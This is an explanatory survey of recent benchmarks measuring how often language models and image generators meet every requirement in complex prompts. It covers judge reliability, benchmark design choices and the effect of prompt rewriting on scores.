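The most direct remedy is to repeat the human test whenever important new generators appear. It needn't be as large as the 2025 audit. If GenEval and people had disagreed on a quarter of Gemini's images, the gap between their scores on a random 100 images would have had a standard error of about 4.7 points, so 100 images would probably have been enough to detect a gap of 17.7 points. Detecting a three-point gap would take thousands of images.

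People's standards can change between audits. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on pairs of text models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes still rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month for each model. After the researchers subtracted the trend on pairs that didn't include the model, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. An image audit could use the same correction by mixing old images into each new batch and checking whether annotators have become stricter about them.

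Kamath and colleagues also recommend open judge models. Many benchmarks use GPT-4o, which its developer can change or withdraw, so old scores may not be reproducible. Anyone can keep the exact version of an open model. Using an open judge did not reduce accuracy in their tests, where Soft-TIFA's AUROC was 94.5% with Qwen3-VL and 90.6% with GPT-4o.

*Who Drifted* (2026), written for language-model systems, proposes detecting changes in a judge by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labeled. Since the items and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge.

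That check would have missed GenEval's problem because GenEval's detector never changed. The detector would have scored the same old images the same way each time, even as it became less accurate on new ones. Keeping the same judge makes scores reproducible but doesn't ensure that they stay accurate. A new judge can restore accuracy, but the older generators' images then need rescoring before they can be compared with new ones.

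A third approach is to generate new prompts for each test, so that developers can't tune a generator to a published list. *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025) introduced MT2IE, in which one vision-language model both writes the prompts and scores the images. The model starts with a simple scene, such as a dog chasing a ball through a park, then adds a frisbee, a bird and so on. Four starting scenes with five versions each make 20 prompts.

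MT2IE ranked eight generators using 20 prompts. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.857 with one based on GenAI-Bench's 1,600 prompts, which means the rankings disagreed on the order of two of the 28 pairs of generators. But both rankings used VQAScore, so they could share the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't show that people would rank the generators this way. MT2IE also uses the same model to write the prompts and score the images, and that model may write prompts about things it recognizes easily.

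In another version, MT2IE adapts to each generator by making the next prompt harder after a high score and simpler after a low one. This avoids prompts that are far too easy or too hard, but a wrong score from the judge now also affects the prompts that follow. Because each generator gets different prompts, Chen and colleagues multiply its scores by a measure of the prompts' grammatical complexity. This is a rough guide to difficulty, since "seven cows" is harder to draw than "two cows" but no more complex grammatically.

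*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives competing generators the same new prompts. Its software broke 14,845 long image descriptions into parts such as subject, setting and lighting, which it can recombine in about a trillion ways. A language model turns each combination into a prompt and a checklist. A judge model then compares two generators' images twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the results update a running leaderboard.

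To test whether new prompts prevent overfitting, the researchers tried 26 settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one set of 500 prompts, then tested the best setting on three new sets of prompts. Its average rank fell from first to 22nd according to VQAScore, and to 19th according to another scorer. For a second generator, the best settings kept fairly high ranks, but their gains over the default almost disappeared. Because the experiment changed only the settings used to make images, it is weaker evidence about developers who train a generator on the kinds of prompts the benchmark produces. That training could also help with new prompts of the same kinds.

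On 150 pairs of images, people and the judge gave the same verdict on prompt-following (first image, second image or tie) 84.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings still depend on the judge, so new prompts don't remove the need for human audits. The leaderboard gives only relative ratings, which can show that one generator follows prompts better than another but not how often either succeeds. Running it for 250 rounds took about 48 hours for each quality measured, and placing a new generator requires about 450 images.

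## How often text generators meet every requirement

Frontier models pass almost all of IFEval, whose prompts have at most three simple requirements. On harder tests from 2026, even the best models often miss at least one requirement. COMPLEXIF, which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most detailed of these tests.

### Requirements spread over a conversation

COMPLEXIF introduces requirements at different points in a conversation and checks whether the model's last reply meets all of them. In one conversation, the user asks for a poem with the words "land", "river" and "forest" in quotation marks, each followed by an unquoted explanation. Two turns later, the user adds that every sentence after the first must begin with the last word of the previous sentence. In the fourth turn, the user asks for a final revision without repeating either rule, but both still apply.

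The researchers built these conversations in five steps:

1. A language model removed the output requirements from prompts in older benchmarks, which left a bank of plain tasks.
2. For each task, the researchers drew one to three requirements from IFBench's list, all of which a program can check.
3. A language model planned four to ten user turns and worked the requirements into them. The first requirement always came in the opening turn.
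4. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 played the assistant, and a simulated user adjusted each later turn to what the assistant had written.
5. The same model wrote up to eight final replies. The researchers kept the task only if at least one reply met every requirement.

They then removed some tasks with the most common types of requirement, which left 1,245 tasks. All 14 models received the same conversations, including the earlier assistant replies, and wrote only the last reply. The table shows how often some of these models met every requirement.

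| Model | One requirement | Two | Three | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 19.5% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

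The best model failed more than half the tasks. Most models met three requirements about a third as often as they met one, whether their single-requirement rate was 16% or 41%. Only the two Gemini models met three about half as often as one.

A random sample of such conversations would probably produce lower scores, because the filter in the fifth step removes any task that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 failed eight times in a row. A task can also pass the filter through one lucky success in eight attempts. Xu and colleagues looked at 1,168 of the tasks individually and found 421 that none of the 14 models had solved.

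The filter may also hide part of the effect of adding requirements. On average, models met 33.4% of requirements given alone, 40.1% of those given in pairs and 37.6% of those given in threes. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding requirements doesn't make each one harder to meet. But a very hard requirement is less likely to pass the filter when the same reply must also meet two others, so the tasks with several requirements probably contain easier ones. That could explain why Harada and colleagues, who used the same writing tasks for every number of requirements, found that each requirement did become harder to meet as others were added.

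### Up to twelve requirements at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to 12 requirements. Software checked that the requirements were compatible, but a prompt could be included even if no model had solved it. One example asks for an essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e". It must have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contain no word longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

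For prompts with *k* requirements, the average share of individual requirements met closely followed

rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added requirement made a model about 8% less likely to meet any given requirement. When tested one at a time, the requirements in longer prompts were as hard on average as those in shorter prompts, so their difficulty can't explain the decline.

On prompts with eight requirements, models met about 41% of the requirements but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. A model with a 41% chance of meeting each requirement independently would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time (0.41⁸), so most of the successes presumably came from the few strongest models. GPT-5.5 met every requirement at least half the time on prompts with up to six requirements, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so with up to five. Twelve of the 15 models were already below half at three requirements.

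Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on COMPLEXIF, did worse here than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. This may be partly because it put its answer between tags, as the prompt required, only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the software scored the entire response, including any notes before the answer.

### Tone, audience and persona

Programs check every requirement in the two tests above. The second part of COMPLEXIF has 1,471 tasks with requirements such as tone and persona, based on prompts from AdvancedIF. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and their rubrics, which have a median of six items. The researchers again kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved within eight tries.

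Models met 90.6% of individual rubric items, compared with 37.5% of the requirements in the first part. However, they met every item on only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks. That share averaged 75.7% for tasks with one to three items and 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20, although only 24 tasks had that many.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 76.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72.9%. The lead is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 follows such instructions better, because this part includes only tasks it had already solved at least once.

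Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of three judges, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. All three graded the same replies, and a model's final score is the average of the three judges' scores. On average, a model's most lenient judge scored it 7.1 points higher than its strictest. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient and GPT-5.5 the strictest. The judges still ranked the 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

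Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of individual items. Since about 90% of the judged items passed, much of that agreement could be chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT-OSS 120B favored its own replies, but Claude Opus 4.6 may have favored its own. It scored them 8.3 points higher than the other two judges did on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies 8.0 points higher. For models from other companies, the gap was at most 6.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 would still have ranked first if either of the other judges had done all the scoring.

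### What reasoning adds

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Xu and colleagues switched this on and off for two open models and compared three levels of effort for a third:

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7% | 23.1% |

These are whole-prompt rates on the part of COMPLEXIF that programs check. Reasoning helped the Qwen models more than size did, since going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters added only about seven points. Reasoning also made their responses about eight times as long, which makes them slower and more expensive to generate.

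In the main comparison, the proprietary models used reasoning and most of the open ones didn't. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which had 31.5%. The gap between open and proprietary models is therefore partly due to this difference in settings.

Reasoning helps most when a task requires working something out. On FIREBENCH's table-sorting task, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 succeeded 16% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. But on following output formats, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 39.9%, lower than the ordinary version's 65.6%.

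In Vasileva's experiments, having models plan before responding didn't increase the number of requirements they could handle. Letting them correct their own work, or taking the best of five attempts, increased it by only one or two.

### Ten turns and fifty turns

COMPLEXIF's conversations have four to ten user turns, and Xu and colleagues found no sign that longer ones were harder. Models met requirements stated in the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final reply. The conversations were hard because models had to meet several requirements at once.

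Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found that models met requirements clearly less often as conversations grew longer. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which a user with an invented job and interests asks about the day's activities. The requirements came from real chatbot conversations and included "All responses must be snarky". The researchers dropped any requirement that models tended to meet without being asked, or that judge models often disagreed about. A judge model checked every reply.

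The tests covered ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The table shows the average fall in the share of replies that met every current requirement.

| How the user gives the requirements | Fall from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One requirement at the start | 26% |
| Three at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63% overstates the effect of length, because it compares replies that had to meet one requirement with replies that had to meet three. But requirements seem harder to meet when they are added gradually than when they are given together. After the third was added, models did worse than at the same turn in conversations that started with all three.

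Each time the user replaced the old requirement with a new one, accuracy returned to about its level in the first turn, then fell faster than it had at the start. Models can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they have trouble continuing to follow it.

The two studies are compatible. A fall of 26% spread evenly over the conversation is about half a percent per turn, or about 0.1 points per turn at COMPLEXIF's average pass rate of 25%. Xu and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.53 points per turn with a standard error of 0.46, so their test couldn't have detected a decline that small.

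Other design differences would make forgetting rarer in COMPLEXIF. Its earlier assistant replies came from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and in the poem conversation they follow the user's rules, which gives the tested model examples. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own replies, so one lapse may make the next more likely. COMPLEXIF's filter would also have discarded any conversation in which the strong model forgot a rule in all eight final replies.

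Some of the decline in SEQUOR may be due to missing text rather than forgetting. When a conversation became too long for a model to process, the software removed the oldest turns, which could include the requirement itself. This can't explain the 27% fall when requirements were randomly added and replaced, because in those conversations the user had always stated the current requirements within the previous 15 turns.

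Most of the models in SEQUOR are small or old, and stronger ones may decline less. The score of the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by at most 12% with one requirement at a time or random changes, by 25% with three requirements from the start, and by 40% when the user added them gradually.

### Requirements inside requirements

Software developers often ask a model for output with several layers. For example, they might ask for a news brief as a JSON object (a structured format that programs can read) with a headline and a list of three bullet points. The headline must include "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters, and each bullet point can have at most 15 words.

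Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, tested seven models on 600 prompts with zero to three levels of nesting. To check whether real prompts use nesting, they examined 606 format-specifying prompt templates from open-source software and found it in 68% of them. Their checking program finds the part of the response that a requirement applies to and tests only that part. If the part is missing, every requirement inside it also fails.

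| Levels of nesting | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 52.0% |
| One | 49.3% | 42.0% | 38.0% | 3.3% |
| Two | 43.3% | 28.0% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Three | 35.3% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 1.3% |

Every model lost at least 36 points at the first level. Deeper prompts probably also contain more requirements, since each new layer can add some, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of nesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also set to high reasoning effort, which may explain part of their lead.

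These results seem to conflict with those from LIFT-Bench, where models did better when each requirement applied to one section of a document than when it applied to the whole response. But LIFT-Bench gives credit for each requirement met, and its outline already specifies where every section goes. IFHierBench counts only perfect responses, and one mistake in an outer layer can cause everything inside it to fail.

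LIFT-Bench also has the newest models of any test in this section. Goldstein and colleagues published these average scores in October 2026:

| Model | Requirements for single sections | Requirements for the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

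Because these are weighted averages over requirements, they say little about how often a document meets all of them.

Strong models can handle many requirements when those requirements are spread across different sections. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of requirements in one section the same while adding more elsewhere in the document. Each increase lowered the section's score by 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

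### Business software and agents

A small formatting error can stop a business program that reads a model's output. FIREBENCH tests this kind of use with 2,470 samples in six categories. Models must sort tables, follow output formats, collect 10 to 15 details from a customer in a fixed order, decline questions they can't answer, include required content and leave out forbidden content.

DeepSeek V3.1 had the best average, at 74.0%, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning had 72.7%. Scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-4.1 did best on formats (86.9%) and on collecting details in order (76.3%), but sorted only 32.5% of tables correctly. The scores for collecting details may be slightly too low, because the same model also played the customer and could fail the test by giving a wrong answer in that role.

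Zhang and colleagues suspect that models memorise common formats instead of learning to follow whatever format they are given. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B always succeeded when told to put the answer in a standard typesetting command with curly brackets. When the prompt asked for square brackets instead, their success rates fell to 53% and 73% respectively.

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, often work from much longer instructions. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combined system prompts from 50 real agents with user requests to make 707 instructions, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements. No model followed more than 27.2% of the instructions completely, and none met more than 59.8% of the individual requirements. Hardly any model fully followed an instruction of more than 6,000 words.

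Models were particularly likely to fail requirements that apply only under some condition, such as including a keyword if the output exceeds 100 words. When the researchers removed the condition from requirements that models had failed and tested them again, the models succeeded in more than 30% of cases. This suggests that the original errors in those cases were in determining whether the condition applied.

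Those rates are out of date because AGENTIF tested models from 2024 and early 2025. FIREBENCH tested models from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken those too. Even COMPLEXIF and IFHierBench tested no Claude model later than version 4.6, and Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

Later tests of agents give higher figures, although they use different tasks. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) tested four commercial agents on everyday tasks in December 2025, and the best, Manus, scored 0.645. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules that came into play, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. Each task had 10 to 27 rules that could be scored. If failures were independent, a model that followed 85.9% of rules would follow every scorable rule 22% of the time in a task with 10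 of them and about 2% of the time in a task with 27.

Some of that success may be accidental, because a model can satisfy a rule by doing what it would have done anyway. Huang and colleagues ran tasks without certain rules to see how models behaved by default, and labeled other rules by hand. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that went against their defaults than they did overall.

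### What models get wrong

Exact counts and positions cause many of the failures. In IFHierBench, the hardest requirement was to write an exact number of characters, which the seven models did 53.5% of the time on average. They met exact word counts 67.3% of the time and started a given paragraph with the required word 73.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 did much better, meeting character counts 90.1% of the time and word counts 96.7% of the time. Mao and Chen suggest that models get less practice with character counts because IFEval doesn't check for them. Models also write in tokens, which don't directly show how many characters they contain.

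Many of these failures are near misses. Vasileva gave partial credit as well as a pass or fail, so writing 48 words when the prompt required 50 earned 0.96. Llama 3.1 405B passed only 46.4% of requirements but averaged 74.6% with partial credit. As prompts got longer, scores fell most on requirements about the structure of the whole text, which a model has to track as it writes. A single mistake can also break several rules, since writing the wrong number of sentences fails every requirement that depends on that number.

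The hardest requirement in COMPLEXIF is a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed all 369 of their attempts, and the two Gemini models succeeded in six of 62. In the poem conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule about quotation marks and linked two of its three pairs of sentences correctly. But in the other pair, the first sentence ended with "sea" and the second began with "Sea-light", so the poem failed.

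With longer rubrics, a good reply often fails because it misses one instruction. In one COMPLEXIF task, the system prompt tells the model to play a social media strategist whose knowledge of trends ends in early 2023, and to say so if a user asks about anything later. In the fifth turn, the user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone, gave useful advice, included hashtags and an emoji, and didn't disparage any competitors. It met five of the six requirements but failed the task because it presented its advice as the latest from June 2024.

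## How often image generators meet every requirement

The best image generators of 2026 meet about 97% of the individual requirements in everyday prompts, but the best one completes fewer than a quarter of the tasks on the hardest published prompts. The figures differ because the researchers used different prompts, and because some counted requirements while others counted whole tasks.

### Everyday prompts

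*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators on 600 prompts written by a language model, each with one to five requirements in its short version. The requirements fall into 27 types, including facial expressions, hand actions and pronouns. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the images met each requirement, and the overall score is the average success rate across ten broader groups. On short English prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o came first with 92.8%, followed by Google's Imagen 4 Ultra with 91.5%. Qwen-Image scored 78.8% and the much older SDXL 39.8%. Scores have since risen, and an entry from December 2025 on the UniGenBench leaderboard reached 95.8% on short English prompts and 95.4% on long ones.

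A language model made the long prompts by adding detail to the short ones, and some generators did better on the long prompts. FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, rose from 61.3% to 69.4%. The added detail may have stated things that the short prompts only implied. But it also changed the list of requirements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

*TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, using 2,500 prompts in a short and a long version that ask for the same thing. For example, "The birds are more numerous than the fish" becomes a long sentence about feathers at dawn and fish gliding below the surface. Length alone made little difference to the best generator, GPT-4o, which scored 89.2% with the short versions and 88.3% with the long ones on about a tenth of the prompts. DALL-E 3, which came second on the short versions, scored 75.0% and 70.8%.

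GPT-4o was also the judge in that study, so it graded its own images. Favoritism probably doesn't explain its lead, because the gap between the same two generators was even larger on UniGenBench++, where Gemini was the judge (92.8% to 69.2%).

WeGenBench, the newest of these general tests, uses prompts that partly follow the mix of subjects in real traffic. Liang and colleagues wrote nearly 18,000 yes/no questions for it. GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 both scored 97%, Seedream 4.5 scored 96%, and the weakest open generator scored 86%. If the questions are spread over the 2,000 prompts scored this way, each prompt has about nine. A generator with an independent 97% chance of meeting each requirement would then meet all of them in about 76% of prompts (0.97⁹).

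Those scores leave out prompts that the commercial systems refused. GPT-Image-2 returned 1,961 images for the 2,000 prompts and Seedream 4.5 returned 1,993. Counting a refusal as a failure would lower GPT-Image-2's score to about 95% and erase its lead.

### Long requests from real users

Like GenEval before them, these tests no longer separate the leading generators well. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) took harder prompts from a public "arena", a website where people submit prompts and vote on the resulting images. From the prompts submitted between January and March 2026, they picked 310 that were especially long, averaging about 430 words, and had especially many requirements.

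Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into a list of yes/no questions, 31 on average and 88 at most. Gemini 3 Flash then answered them from the image. As in the DSG method, a question fails automatically if the object it depends on is missing.

The best of 11 commercial systems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro), met 85.5% of the requirements. It scored a similar 84.8 out of 100 in the four-system study that used weights and penalties. Of the other 10 systems, Grok Imagine met 84.9%, GPT-Image-1.5 79.6% and Ideogram 3.0 52.3%. All 11 scored between 89% and 97% on DPG-Bench, an older test whose prompts average about 70 words.

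The 85.5% is the share of individual requirements met, and Ban and colleagues don't report how many images met all of them. If failures were independent, a generator with that rate would complete 0.855³¹, or less than 1%, of prompts with 31 requirements, and it would need a rate of about 98% to complete half of them. The true completion rate is probably higher than 1% because one missing object causes several failures at once.

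In one example, the user asked for a studio portrait of a woman with waist-length burgundy hair, two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specified wording, and lip and nose rings. Gemini 3 Pro Image failed about 17 of the 74 requirements, including the extra pupils, the tattoo's exact text and the lip ring, though someone who hadn't read the prompt might not notice anything missing.

Few requests are that long. In a random sample of 10,000 prompts from the same website, the average prompt had about 18 requirements and was a quarter as long. A generator that met 97% of requirements would meet every requirement in about 58% of 18-requirement prompts, again assuming independence, so ordinary use probably produces many images that miss only a few requirements.

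The exact score also depends on who writes the list. When GPT-5.4 wrote it instead, with about 43 questions per prompt, every system's score fell by 5 to 9 points. No system moved more than one place in the ranking, although Grok Imagine passed Gemini 3 Pro Image, 80.3% to 80.2%.

The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93.0% of 1,810 questions, which would mean about two wrong verdicts on a list of 31. The best system fails between four and five requirements per image, so any single failure the judge reports may well be wrong. The averages should be more reliable, since some of the errors cancel out.

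### GenOlympiad

Researchers can make a prompt harder by adding requirements or by requiring reasoning. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) does both in one benchmark. Arena-T2I Hard mostly adds requirements. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) focused on reasoning in *GenOlympiad*, whose 801 tasks average only 2.2 hard questions each.

One task asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. In another, a compass needle on a boat must point at the setting sun. The tasks cover nine abilities:

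- quantity and precision, such as exact counts, angles and instrument readings
- latent computation, where the generator needs a result that the prompt doesn't give
- physical consistency, such as water jets from different heights landing in the right places
- spatial and 3D reasoning
- text fidelity
- symbolic systems, such as circuits, molecules and sheet music
- long-range consistency, such as a comic character who keeps the same hat and rings
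- world knowledge
- counterfactual instructions, which contradict what people would normally expect

The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to write about 1,600 tasks, based on their examples and instructions, and a grading program for each. To remove easy tasks, they tried each one on five generators and kept it only if fewer than three got full marks and the average score across all five was low.

A judge model that has to count 23 dice at a glance will often get it wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore split the work into small steps:

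1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers a few easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice and whether their top faces are visible. If any answer is no, the image scores zero.
2. The judge locates each die, and the software draws a box around it on the image. For the compass, the software extends the needle into a line and outlines the sun.
3. The judge looks at the marked image and checks that each mark is in the right place. If one isn't, the software tries again, up to a limit.
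4. The judge reads the number on each die.
5. An ordinary program counts the boxes, adds up the numbers and compares the results with 23 and 131.

The judge only reports what is inside a box. It does no arithmetic and doesn't decide whether the image followed the prompt. An image earns the strict mark if it passes every hard question. The relaxed score gives partial credit, so an image of 23 dice that add up to 130 would earn some.

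To test the grading, 41 people answered 365 of the questions, with three people per question. The automatic verdict matched the majority on 95.3% of them. Much of this agreement came from the drawn boxes and lines. On 117 hard questions that needed them, the judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time with the drawings and 68.4% of the time when asked directly. The system was more often too strict than too lenient. It failed 13 of the 187 answers that people passed and passed four of the 178 that they failed. Reaching this accuracy took an average of 59.5 calls to the judge per image.

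### Tasks that drop out

Sometimes the software can't locate the evidence because an object is too small, overlaps others or has a form it doesn't recognize. It then drops the task for that generator, which seems better than recording an unreliable verdict but means that generators aren't all graded on the same tasks.

The software drops more tasks for weaker generators. Across 25 systems, the rank correlation between the share of dropped tasks and the strict score was −0.92. Suppose two generators each make 100 images, and ten of each generator's images succeed. If the software drops ten of the first generator's failures and 40 of the second's, the first scores 10/90, or 11%, and the second 10/60, or 17%. The real gap between strong and weak generators is therefore probably wider than the gap in their scores. Some dropped images may be good ones with partly hidden objects, which would have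 the opposite effect. The comparison with human answers can't show how often this happens, because all 365 of its questions had received a verdict.

### The scores

| System | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by code | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
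| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| FLUX.2 dev (open) | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 2.2 | 5.7 |

A second run of GPT-Image-2.5 gave a strict score of 14.2, so chance doesn't explain Nano Banana Pro's nine-point lead. The choice of tasks might explain part of it. Hu and colleagues built their model examples around prompts that GPT-Image-2 had failed, and told Claude to avoid the kinds of prompt it could solve. The five generators used to discard easy tasks also included GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, but not Nano Banana Pro or GPT-Image-2.5. GPT-Image-2.5 may still share some of its predecessor's weaknesses. On another 2026 benchmark, described in Tongyi Lab's *Beyond Basic Generation*, GPT-Image-2 led every other system, including Nano Banana Pro, by about five points.

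The top two systems in the table are language models. They wrote a web page whose code draws the picture, and a browser rendered it. Code suits many of these tasks because, for example, a loop that runs 23 times draws exactly 23 dice. These models could also search the web for facts. But their pictures were plainer, and GPT-4.1 rated both models' images 4.61 out of 10 for looks, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

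### One generator on five tests

Results for Google's image generator Nano Banana, also called Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, cover enough of these tests to show why scores vary so widely.

| Test | What the score counts | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | Requirements | 95.4% |
| UniGenBench++, short English prompts | Requirements | 87.5% |
| GenEval 2, original prompts | Requirements | 84.4% |
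| Arena-T2I Hard | Requirements | 76.8% |
| GenEval 2, original prompts | Whole prompts | 31.0% |
| GenOlympiad, strict | Whole tasks | 5.5% |

Both GenEval 2 rates come from the same images, so the drop from 84.4% to 31.0%, the largest in the table, is entirely due to the counting rule.

The drop from 31.0% to 5.5% probably reflects harder individual requirements, since Hu and colleagues selected for difficulty. Both scores count only complete successes, so the counting rule can't explain the drop. The number of requirements can't explain it either, because GenEval 2's prompts have three to ten and GenOlympiad's tasks have about two hard ones plus a few easy ones. Even with partial credit, Nano Banana scored only 15.3 on GenOlympiad's tasks.

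GenOlympiad leaves out tasks that most generators can do, so low scores are expected. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a low score is weak evidence of how often a generator fails in normal use. The benchmark is more useful for finding which abilities a generator lacks.

### Rewriting the prompt first

In prompt rewriting, a language model expands or rewords a prompt before the generator receives it. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite every GenOlympiad prompt for GPT-Image-2.5, and the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The grading programs still checked the image against the original task.

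For the dice, a rewriter could calculate that 16 sixes and seven fives make 23 dice totaling 131, then specify those faces in the prompt so that the generator would only have to draw them.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two of the columns below, once with an image generator and once as one of the two models that drew by code. The figures are strict scores.

| Kind of task | GPT-Image-2.5 alone | With GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting | GPT-5.6 Sol drawing by code |
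|---|---|---|---|
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Long-range consistency | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Symbolic systems | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 |

On latent computation, GPT-Image-2.5 went from its lowest score on any kind of task to the level of the coding model. It could evidently draw most of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol could draw, but it hadn't been able to work them out. Exact quantities and spatial reasoning are different. There, rewriting left the generator well behind the code, which suggests that the trouble lies in the drawing. (The fall from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial tasks may be partly noise, since each kind has fewer than a hundred or so tasks.)

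When a language model rewrites an image generator's prompts, the score measures the two models together, and the rewriter may account for most of the success. Hu and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling Claude to avoid any task whose result a language model could compute and then describe in plain words. They also ruled out tasks that a rewriter could simplify, such as a front view of a microwave with a decorated note stuck to its back, where the rewriter could leave out the hidden note. The large gain from rewriting with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that many tasks with results a language model could compute were included anyway.

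The choice of rewriter matters. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model trained specifically to rewrite image prompts, left the strict score almost unchanged at 15.1.

Rewriting prompts can also make results worse. Liang and colleagues tested the open generator Ernie-Image-Turbo with and without its built-in prompt enhancement. It met 92% of the checklist either way, but its score for rendering requested text fell from 0.75 to 0.65 with enhancement, probably because the rewriter added unrequested words.

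The score of the whole system matters to someone buying images, but it can mislead someone comparing generators. Liang and colleagues report that automatic prompt enhancement is especially common in commercial systems, including GPT-Image-2, Seedream 4.5 and Nano Banana 2. If one of these is compared with an open generator that received the user's exact words, the difference in scores may partly reflect the language model that rewrote the prompt. The GenEval 2 study reported results for original and expanded prompts separately, which seems the right practice wherever the evaluator can control prompt expansion.

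### Do preference votes track adherence?

Ban and colleagues conclude that a generator's rank on a public arena only weakly predicts how well it follows prompts. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on the arena but fourth of 11 on the Arena-T2I Hard benchmark, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th on the arena but tenth on the benchmark. Hu and colleagues, however, report a strong correlation between GenOlympiad scores and ratings on three arenas.

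The two orderings of the 11 systems disagree less than it sounds. Their Spearman correlation, calculated from the ranks that Ban and colleagues print, is about 0.64. Most of the mismatch comes from the two systems they single out, and without those the correlation is about 0.87.

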